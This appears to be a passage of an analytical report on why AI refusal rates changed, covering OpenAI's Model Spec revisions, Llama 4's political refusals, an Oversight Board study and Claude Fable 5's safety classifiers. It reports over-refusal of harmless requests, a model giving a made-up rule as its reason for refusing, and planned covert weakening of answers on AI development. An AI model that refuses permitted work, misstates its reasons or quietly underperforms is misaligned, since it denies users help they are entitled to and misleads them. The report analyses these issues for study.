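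Retraining is likely to help frontier models less. Their developers already train on borderline examples, so much of the easy improvement has probably happened. The remaining false refusals tend to involve subjects like cybersecurity and chemical weapons, where the model may understand the request and the difficulty is deciding how much risk to accept. Training the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly doesn't settle that when the same prompt could be either. OpenAI's controlled experiment, which comes closest to testing a frontier model, found small gains on harmless prompts.

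This objection is much weaker for the early part of the decline, because Chen and colleagues retrained Llama 2, one of the models that made over-refusal notorious in 2023. They didn't test the 70B version, which Röttger and colleagues had used, but the 13B model improved at least as much as the 7B one.

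## OpenAI's rule changes since 2025

Better training can reduce false refusals under unchanged rules, but OpenAI has also loosened some of its rules. The company publishes them in the Model Spec, so anyone can compare the versions. It is much harder to tell when a new rule reached users, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published refusal rates from before and after any of the changes.

### Two versions of the Model Spec

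OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) in May 2024. The version that OpenAI (2025) released the following February puts more weight on users' freedom. In it, OpenAI commits to "intellectual freedom" and adds a guideline, "No topic is off limits", under which the model should never avoid a subject just because it is sensitive or controversial. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject isn't neutral, because it favours the prevailing view. If a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write one, while noting that his regime killed millions.

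| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica and extreme gore | The model should not produce them | The model should not produce them, except where the context makes them appropriate |
| Swearing | No unsolicited profanity | The model avoids it by default, but a user can override this, even by implication |
| Persuasion | The model should inform, not influence | The model may argue most positions on request, but not manipulate the political views of particular people or groups |
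| Translating or editing the user's own text | The model should never refuse | The model should usually comply, but not with sexual content involving minors and without refining dangerous details |
| Dangerous information | No instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | No detailed steps for anything illicit or harmful to people or property |

OpenAI's examples show how its rules on persuasion changed. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade the user. In the 2025 version, a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, and nearly the same reply breaks the rules. The cases differ, though, because only the second user asked to be persuaded.

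Some of the new restrictions in the last two rows of the table may just spell out what OpenAI already wanted, rather than tighten its rules. The 2024 draft had a general rule against facilitating illegal activity, and OpenAI meant the 2025 version to cover every reason its models should refuse.

Some of the apparent new freedoms were also already in the 2024 draft. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* illustrates the change with a user who asks about "legal insider trading" and gets an answer without moral judgement. The 2024 draft already had an example about trading restrictions, and the draft told the model to assume good intentions and never preach when refusing. Its examples also included the shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting methods, and gave a helpful answer as the ideal response. If ChatGPT refused that request in mid-2024, it was breaking the rules of the time,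 so a later version that answered would not be evidence of looser rules.

### Erotica and gore

The 2025 exception allows erotica and gore in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*, called this a notable shift because the model could now produce such content without warnings in appropriate contexts.

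OpenAI's own examples are more restrictive than that suggests. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model may refuse or write a version without explicit detail, but an explicit version breaks the rule. In another example, the model tells a user that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit sexually explicit content.

So the new rule allowed the model to write the milder story but didn't require it to. This makes the change hard to detect in any measurement, because OpenAI could train one model to refuse and the next to write the story, and both would follow the 2025 rules.

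### When the new rules reached the models

When OpenAI published the new spec in February 2025, it wrote that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. Under the spec, a model should follow the version it learned in training and ignore later ones. The 2024 draft was even further from practice, because OpenAI had not yet used it in training in that form. Parts of the draft, however, came from guidelines that OpenAI had used.

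OpenAI updates models without renaming them, so it may well have applied the new rules to a version of ChatGPT people were already using. Even then, OpenAI would have changed the model's training along with its rules.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. OpenAI collected difficult prompts for each principle in the spec and found that its models followed the principles significantly better than its best system did in May 2024. It thought policy updates might explain some of the difference but credited most of it to "enhanced alignment", which here presumably means better training.

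OpenAI thus credits better models more than rule changes, but its result is weak evidence about refusals. The test covers everything in the spec, including honesty and writing style, so a model could improve a lot without refusing any less. OpenAI also showed the results in a chart without stating the rates, and it didn't explain how it separated the effect of better models from that of rule changes. It released the prompts, so outsiders could run them on any old models that remain available.

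OpenAI's next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, came out two months after the new spec. On OpenAI's standard test, they answered somewhat fewer harmless requests than the older o1. If the new rules had greatly reduced false refusals, one would expect them to answer more. But OpenAI may have done much of the training before it finished the new rules, and the test may contain few requests on the subjects where the rules became looser.

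### Warnings and images

In the same month as the new spec, OpenAI removed the orange boxes that warned ChatGPT users when a prompt might break its content policy. Diario Digital's *OpenAI elimina advertencias naranjas en ChatGPT para mayor libertad* (2025) reports that Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, called many of the warnings unnecessary.

Removing the warning boxes required no new model, because it changed only the interface. The boxes flagged the user's prompt, so removing them needn't have changed any of ChatGPT's answers. The change is therefore a poor test of how policy alone affects refusals. The content policy stayed the same, according to *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025). Some users probably found ChatGPT more permissive that month even if it refused as often as before.

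OpenAI changed its image rules in March 2025, when it put a new image generator into ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described the change as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. For example, the new rules gave users more freedom to make pictures of public figures. Because the new rules and the new generator arrived together, either could explain a fall in refused image requests.

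### The adult mode that OpenAI postponed

OpenAI's 2024 draft banned erotica entirely, but the company was already open to allowing it, according to Brown (2024) in *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'*. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced in October 2025 that verified adults would get access to erotica. After criticism, he said OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*.

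The launch was due in the first quarter of 2026 and would have covered text but not images, voice or video. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which draws on documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed and on unnamed sources, describes two technical problems. OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given millions of them access. OpenAI also struggled to allow erotica while still blocking scenes of abuse or non-consensual sex.

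Both problems require the system to distinguish acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. A blanket ban on erotica is easy to apply because the model only has to recognise the subject. A rule that permits some erotica for some users works only if the system can make that distinction, so OpenAI had to get better at it before it could loosen the rule.

OpenAI put the adult mode on indefinite hold in March 2026, Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In September the mode still had no launch date and the restrictions on erotica remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The plan therefore can't have contributed to the fall in refusals up to then. If OpenAI had launched it, researchers could have compared the same model's answers to verified adults and to everyone else.

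### Why OpenAI loosened its rules

User complaints are the best-documented reason. When OpenAI removed the orange warnings, Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour there, asked people to send in "gratuitous / unexplainable denials". Jang asked users whether ChatGPT had ever refused them for no good reason, or for reasons they disagreed with. OpenAI was evidently looking both for mistakes it could fix with better training and for refusals it could prevent only by changing its rules.

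Some of the complaints were clearly about mistakes. Success reports that users on OpenAI's developer forum had seen ChatGPT avoid discussing celebrity deaths, natural disasters and violence in fiction. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and it changed parts of the 2025 spec in response.

Competition is a plausible motive, but the evidence is less direct. Success describes competition as undoubtedly part of the explanation. In the 2025 spec, OpenAI wrote that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". The remark is about companies that build products on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI presumably believes the same about itself.

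OpenAI denies any political aim and says the changes give users more control. TechRadar is suspicious of the timing, because some people who had accused OpenAI of political bias had just gained the power to punish it. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* argues that removing protections is itself a political stance. Neither article offers evidence that political pressure caused the changes.

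The timing also supports the political explanation only in part. In May 2024, months before the US election, OpenAI had already told its models to assume good intentions and had considered allowing erotica. The political explanation is more plausible for the language about intellectual freedom and controversial topics, which OpenAI made prominent only in February 2025.

Commercial pressure doesn't always favour looser rules. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a friendly chatbot brings in engagement and revenue. When users disliked GPT-5's colder tone in August 2025, OpenAI partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. That dispute was about tone, but it shows how quickly complaints can change the product. Some commercial considerations weighed against adult mode, however. Thubron reports that investors were worried about it, that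 xAI had faced threats of legal action over sexualised images from its chatbot Grok, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on products for businesses.

### Tighter rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. With these users, the model must avoid romantic, sexual and violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic, and take extra care with questions about body image and eating. Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* notes that the limits apply even if the user presents the request as fictional, historical or educational. A teenager who wants to act out a battle for a history project could therefore get a refusal, even if the model understands the purpose.

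Curry (2025) reports in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that the rules arrived with a new model, GPT-5.2. That again makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of the model. The pressure in this case came from lawmakers, child safety advocates and the attorneys general of 42 states, who wanted stronger safeguards for children.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which tightens limits on violence, self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that this proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features for adults too and chooses not to. The launch shows that OpenAI can apply stricter rules to one group of users, but the conclusion about its motives is Elgan's own.

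ChatGPT applies the teen version when it predicts that a user is under 18, even if the user has entered an adult's date of birth. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that adults can remove the teen version by verifying their age. It also describes a separate content setting that is on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. The parent may be able to turn this setting off.

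A setting like this would let researchers test the effect of the rules without changing the model. They could send the same borderline prompts with the setting on and off. If ChatGPT used the same model both times, any consistent difference would come from the rules or filters. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a test, so nobody outside the company can say how many extra refusals the setting causes.

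Strict rules also don't guarantee strict behaviour. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, tested the teen version and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised. Stricter written rules may therefore add fewer refusals than the text implies, and the looser spec of 2025 may likewise have removed fewer.

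### Weapons and mass attacks

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced new limits on information about violence. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that, for teenagers, ChatGPT will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even when the question "appears harmless". ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the attackers' weapons and how they got them.

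ChatGPT may also become more cautious with an innocent-looking question if the user's recent chats contain signs of violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, OpenAI planned to introduce the changes over the following weeks. It gave no estimate of how many harmless questions they would affect.

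OpenAI was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit at the time, and Altman had publicly apologised because the company didn't alert police to alarming chat logs connected to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. These legal and reputational pressures are at least as well documented as those behind OpenAI's 2025 relaxation of its rules.

The new limits should lead to more refusals, or at least more partial answers, even if the models are no less capable than before. A historian who asks how the perpetrators of an attack obtained their guns will get less help, and a model that better understands the historian's purpose won't necessarily give more. A public test with fixed labels would count this as a rise in over-refusal, even though OpenAI now wants the model to withhold the details.

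More caution about violence need not make ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's responses with and without safety summaries, a feature meant to help it recognise risks that emerge over several conversations. In everyday chats, the responses were broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference between them. But everyday chats contain few borderline prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how the feature affects responses to those prompts.

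The tightening shows that refusals don't necessarily fall as models improve, since a developer can raise them again when it thinks the risk is too high. It doesn't show that looser rules caused the earlier decline. Anthropic's large improvement on XSTest came in March 2024, before OpenAI published the first version of its spec. OpenAI's looser rules also can't explain why models stopped making mistakes like the one about the Python process, since neither version of the spec called for them. Looser rules better explain changes in how ChatGPT handles political argument, mild erotica and pictures of public figures, which the old rules restricted.

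## Llama 4 and political pressure in the United States

OpenAI published its looser rules but apparently no refusal rates to go with them. Meta did roughly the opposite when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports that Llama 3.3 refused 7% of the time on "debated political and social topics" and Llama 4 less than 2%.

Meta said it wanted to remove bias and make sure Llama could "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". It wrote that all leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet. It also wanted Llama to answer more questions, without passing judgement or favouring some views over others.

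In Meta's tests, Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as xAI's chatbot Grok did, and half as often as Llama 3.3. Meta also reported that "unequal response refusals" were below 1%. These are presumably cases where the model answers a question from one side of a dispute but refuses the matching question from the other. Meta gave no refusal rate for Grok.

Meta didn't say how many prompts it used, who wrote them, which countries' disputes they covered or how it graded the replies. The grading matters a lot because if a user asks whether abortion should be legal and the model sets out both positions without choosing, one grader would count that as an answer and another as a refusal.

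The fall is also small in absolute terms, because Llama 3.3 already answered 93% of these prompts. Llama 2's many false refusals on XSTest had little to do with political opinion, so looser rules on politics could explain little of the improvement since 2023.

### A chosen rule or a better skill

Meta announced that it wanted more answers on political topics and then reported more answers, which looks like a change of rule. A more capable model can fix a refusal to help kill a Python process, because the older model misinterpreted the request. But a model that declines to argue about gun control has usually interpreted the question correctly, so whether it should answer depends on what its developer thinks a chatbot should do in political arguments.

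If so, some of Llama 3.3's refusals may have been correct under Meta's older rules. The announcement doesn't include the old rule, the new one, or refusal rates for other subjects. If Llama 4 also refused fewer harmless chemistry questions, a general improvement in training would become a more plausible explanation.

Greater capability is also a reasonable explanation for fewer refusals. To answer a disputed question well, a model has to know the best arguments on each side, state them in terms their supporters would accept, and separate disputed values from settled facts. A developer might sensibly tell a weak model to decline such questions, then drop that rule once the model can answer them well.

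Llama 4's answers were not always well balanced. GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ rights organisation, complained that some of them referred to conversion therapy, which medical bodies have condemned. In AI Magazine (2025), a GLAAD spokesperson calls this "both-sidesism" that equates junk science with established research. A refusal rate doesn't measure this problem, because a badly balanced answer still counts as an answer.

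Meta made other changes to Llama 4, any of which might have affected refusals. It trained the model on more than twice as much data as Llama 3, gave it a new architecture, and did less supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which Meta had varied the safety data for its experiment on Llama 3 model sizes.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether Llama 4 refuses fewer political questions because of a different rule or greater skill, because Llama 3.3's weights are public. They could instruct the older model to answer political questions even-handedly, then compare its refusals and the quality of its answers with Llama 4's. If Llama 3.3 did about as well, it already had the skill and needed only a different instruction.

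### Pressure before and after Llama 4

Conservatives had long accused Meta of suppressing right-leaning views. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* describes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as working hard to win the Trump administration's favour. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls the Llama 4 change "a pretty blatant ideological play" to make overtures to the administration. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* points out that Meta was concerned specifically with left-leaning bias, while a large body of research had found discrimination by race, gender and nationality.

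This is not very strong evidence of a motive, because Hanna was judging Meta from outside. Meta's comparison with Grok, a rival that advertised its willingness to answer, also suggests an ordinary commercial motive.

The best-documented federal pressure came three and a half months after Llama 4's release, when Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lets agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means they don't slant their answers towards dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for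 them or can readily see them.

One of Trump's examples of past failures is an unnamed model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. His complaint was about unequal treatment, which a developer could fix by refusing such requests for every race. A model that declined every political question might well count as neutral, so Trump's order doesn't clearly push developers towards fewer refusals.

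The guidance that followed mostly requires paperwork. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to obtain each model's usage policy, its model card or similar documentation, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask what a vendor's filters block and how the model does on pairs of politically opposed prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model.

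In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause to limit refusals by AI systems that the government buys. The draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's own discretionary policies, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* interprets this as a response to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and notes that vendors wouldn't have to retrain their models. They would presumably have had to remove filters or change system prompts instead, so the clause was direct pressure for looser rules.

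Companies objected to later drafts as well. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the critics included Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, and that one of the objections was to the "unbiased AI principles". GSA then softened the clause. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the version effective 19 October 2026 mostly drops that term and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

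Other departments kept the original principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for applying them. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October, a day after GSA's softer clause was due to take effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on the order and called compliance mandatory. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

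Political pressure has also begun to extend beyond government contracts. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) objects that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical.

These later measures could have caused Llama 4's change only if Meta anticipated them. Internal messages or testimony about why Meta set its goal would be the most direct evidence of political influence.

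Researchers could study changes since July 2025 by comparing companies that sell to the US government with companies that don't. Political pressure would be a good explanation if refusals on political topics fell mainly in models from the government's suppliers, soon after a new requirement, while those models' refusals on other subjects stayed level. The bias tests and filter descriptions that agencies can now request would help if they were published.

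### Refusals that no rule seems to require

A study by Meta's Oversight Board suggests that rules don't fully explain political refusals. The board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta funds the board through an independent trust but had no role in the research.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies on seven prompts in March 2026. Two prompts asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, and two asked for arguments or satire in favour of violence.

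The researchers used each prompt for four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, in each of ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses. They sent the prompts in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters.

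On average, the models refused 14% of requests to criticise authorities in the five permissive places and 34% in the five restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about nine times higher for the restrictive places. The margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 27 times, probably because there were only ten places. The table shows the rates given in the study for individual models.

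| Refusals to write a critical flyer or limerick | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A separate table in the study matches these figures for Llama 4 but not for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, apparently because someone swapped the labels.

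The pattern was different for requests for opinions, which the models refused 41% of the time for each group of places. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast and the DeepSeek models almost never refused, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to avoid taking a position on any government. This fits Meta's claim that Llama 4 resembles Grok, but the board didn't test Llama 3.3, so it can't confirm that refusals fell between the two versions of Llama.

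The board thinks developers' choices largely explain whether a model gives opinions. Gemini 3 Flash's results support that view, since it wrote every critical flyer and limerick but often wouldn't answer yes or no. The board also thinks some developers trained their models to avoid opinions that might invite accusations of bias. Political complaints can therefore lead to more refusals as well as fewer.

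The flyer results are harder to explain by any rule. Llama 4 wrote all five flyers against each of Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's President Erdoğan, and four of five against Saudi Arabia's crown prince. It wrote none against Xi Jinping or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. A rule against attacking leaders should also have blocked the flyers against Trump, and a rule to follow local law should have blocked those against Erdoğan.

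When a model cites a rule to explain a refusal, that is poor evidence that its developer wrote such a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about the Saudi crown prince on the grounds that it couldn't criticise any specific political leader, yet it wrote all five flyers about Trump. The board could find no such policy and warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable.

The board couldn't determine the cause. It suggests that models may have picked up some of these patterns from their training data, and that later training explains the more consistent ones. Taiwan may be an example. It doesn't punish criticism of its authorities, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise them, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive.

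Other research shows that government-influenced text can affect a model's answers. The Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026. In the study, ChatGPT said in English that China isn't generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that the answer depends on how democracy is defined. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. The example concerns the content of answers rather than refusals, so it supports the training-data explanation only indirectly.

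Safety training could produce the same pattern by accident. Many developers forbid users to break local laws, and a model that has learned to refuse illegal requests may also refuse a request for a flyer that would be illegal in Thailand, even when the user is in Australia. Lu and colleagues found that refusals spread in a similar way from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

If training data can cause political refusals, new data could also have reduced them in Llama 4. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant among the model's data sources. But new data alone seems unlikely to explain why Llama 4 gave opinions so readily yet still refused every request for a flyer about Xi. Meta had deliberately worked on debated topics, but it may never have tested requests for protest flyers about foreign rulers.

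## Claude Fable 5: one model under two sets of rules

Meta changed Llama 4's training, architecture and rules together, so it is hard to tell which change lowered its refusal rate. Anthropic came closer to a controlled test on 9 June 2026, when it released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, initially organisations that defend critical software. Both versions have the same weights, so if Fable 5 consistently refuses harmless requests that Mythos 5 answers, the reason must be the safeguards around the model.

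### How the safeguards work

Anthropic added safety classifiers to Fable 5 for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), and the development of frontier AI. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), which Anthropic calls a fallback. When a classifier flags a request sent through the API, the interface for building software on Fable 5, the developer gets a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback themselves. The same harmless question can get an answer in the app and a refusal through the API.

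The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The filter then uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic (2026) tested the filter on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 achieved a complete attack in more than half of the 41 test environments.

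Anthropic intended those blocks. On its standard test of harmless requests, the two versions had almost the same refusal rate without a system prompt, 0.01% for Fable 5 and 0.03% for Mythos 5, even though Fable 5 had its classifiers on. But Anthropic ran Fable 5 with fallback active, so Opus 4.8 would have answered many of the requests a classifier blocked, and those presumably didn't count as refusals. The test may also contain little ordinary biology, where the new filters were strictest.

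### Blocking school biology on purpose

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, though it expected the classifier to block many harmless requests (false positives). Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and Anthropic thought users in other fields shouldn't have to wait.

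*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small outside test that gives an idea of how broad the filter was. The testers used Anthropic's coding tool to give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
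| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test has no named author or date, and it used only the first 15 questions in each subject, so the exact rates don't mean much. The write-up emphasizes that school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with so few questions that gap could be chance. The results do fit Anthropic's account of a filter set to stop nearly everything biological.

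It is debatable whether these blocks were over-refusals. Blocking the giraffe question was correct under the classifier's rules but a mistake under Anthropic's usage policy, which does not prohibit school biology. Anthropic calls such blocks false positives, which seems the more sensible reading. Either way, Fable 5 could surely have understood the question, so understanding it better would not have prevented the block.

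The filter also distorted tests of Fable 5's ability. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if blocked questions counted as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

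Most users noticed much less. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, which is plausible because most people don't ask about biology or hacking. Those who did were often annoyed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade to the older model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained of overly broad safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

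### Hidden limits on AI development

The loudest complaints were about a hidden safeguard. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other developers of powerful AI move faster, and that they might not have comparable safeguards, so it planned to weaken the model's answers on work such as building infrastructure for training large language models, without telling users. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card. The methods included changing the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

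Critics objected to the hidden limits even though they affected only a small share of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the limits appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called them "secret sabotage" and thought they helped the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Some critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

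Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and made the limits visible. Requests that trigger them now fall back to an Opus model, as biology requests do. But the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes a post in which Anthropic explained that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly. Visible ones are easier to get around, according to LeoDex, so the classifier has to cover more requests.

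Public pressure therefore probably made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests. The change may still have been good, because a researcher who knows about a block can use another model, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may trust it. A test that counts only refusals would have counted none from the hidden limits, and so would have scored the more honest policy as worse.

### The August revision

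When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer could have had more trouble with Fable 5 in July than in June even if the model understood code just as well.

The biology rules changed in the opposite direction on 7 August. Anthropic trains its biology classifier using what it calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. It rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

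In Anthropic's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It has since introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists access to models with looser safeguards.

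Some of the work still blocked is valuable. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Even a model that fully understood such a project might be unable to tell whether the person asking would use the result for medicine or for a weapon.

The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic still wants. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the update, and 100 of them were requests the new rules would also block. An 85% drop leaves 150. If the new classifier still catches all 100, false positives have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it misses some of them, more than 50 of the 150 are false positives, and the new classifier is also less safe.

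Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the threshold for blocking moving towards the dangerous end, and the company says the classifier has also become better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones. That may well be true, but the announcement doesn't give the rate at which the new classifier misses harmful requests, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The rules and the detection are also hard to separate in principle, because the classifier learns the rules from its training data. Retraining it on more detailed rules changes both the policy and the detector. Anthropic could partly separate the two by training one classifier on the old rules and another on the new rules, using the same method, and testing both on the same labelled requests.

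Anthropic describes no change to Fable 5 itself, so a more capable chat model can't have caused the fall in refusals. Whether the rules became looser depends on the starting point. From June to August, Anthropic relaxed its biology rules and refusals fell. But Fable 5's biology rules are still much stricter than those for Opus 4.8, which answered every question in the outside test, so the policy became tighter over a slightly longer period.

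### Better filters with a narrow target

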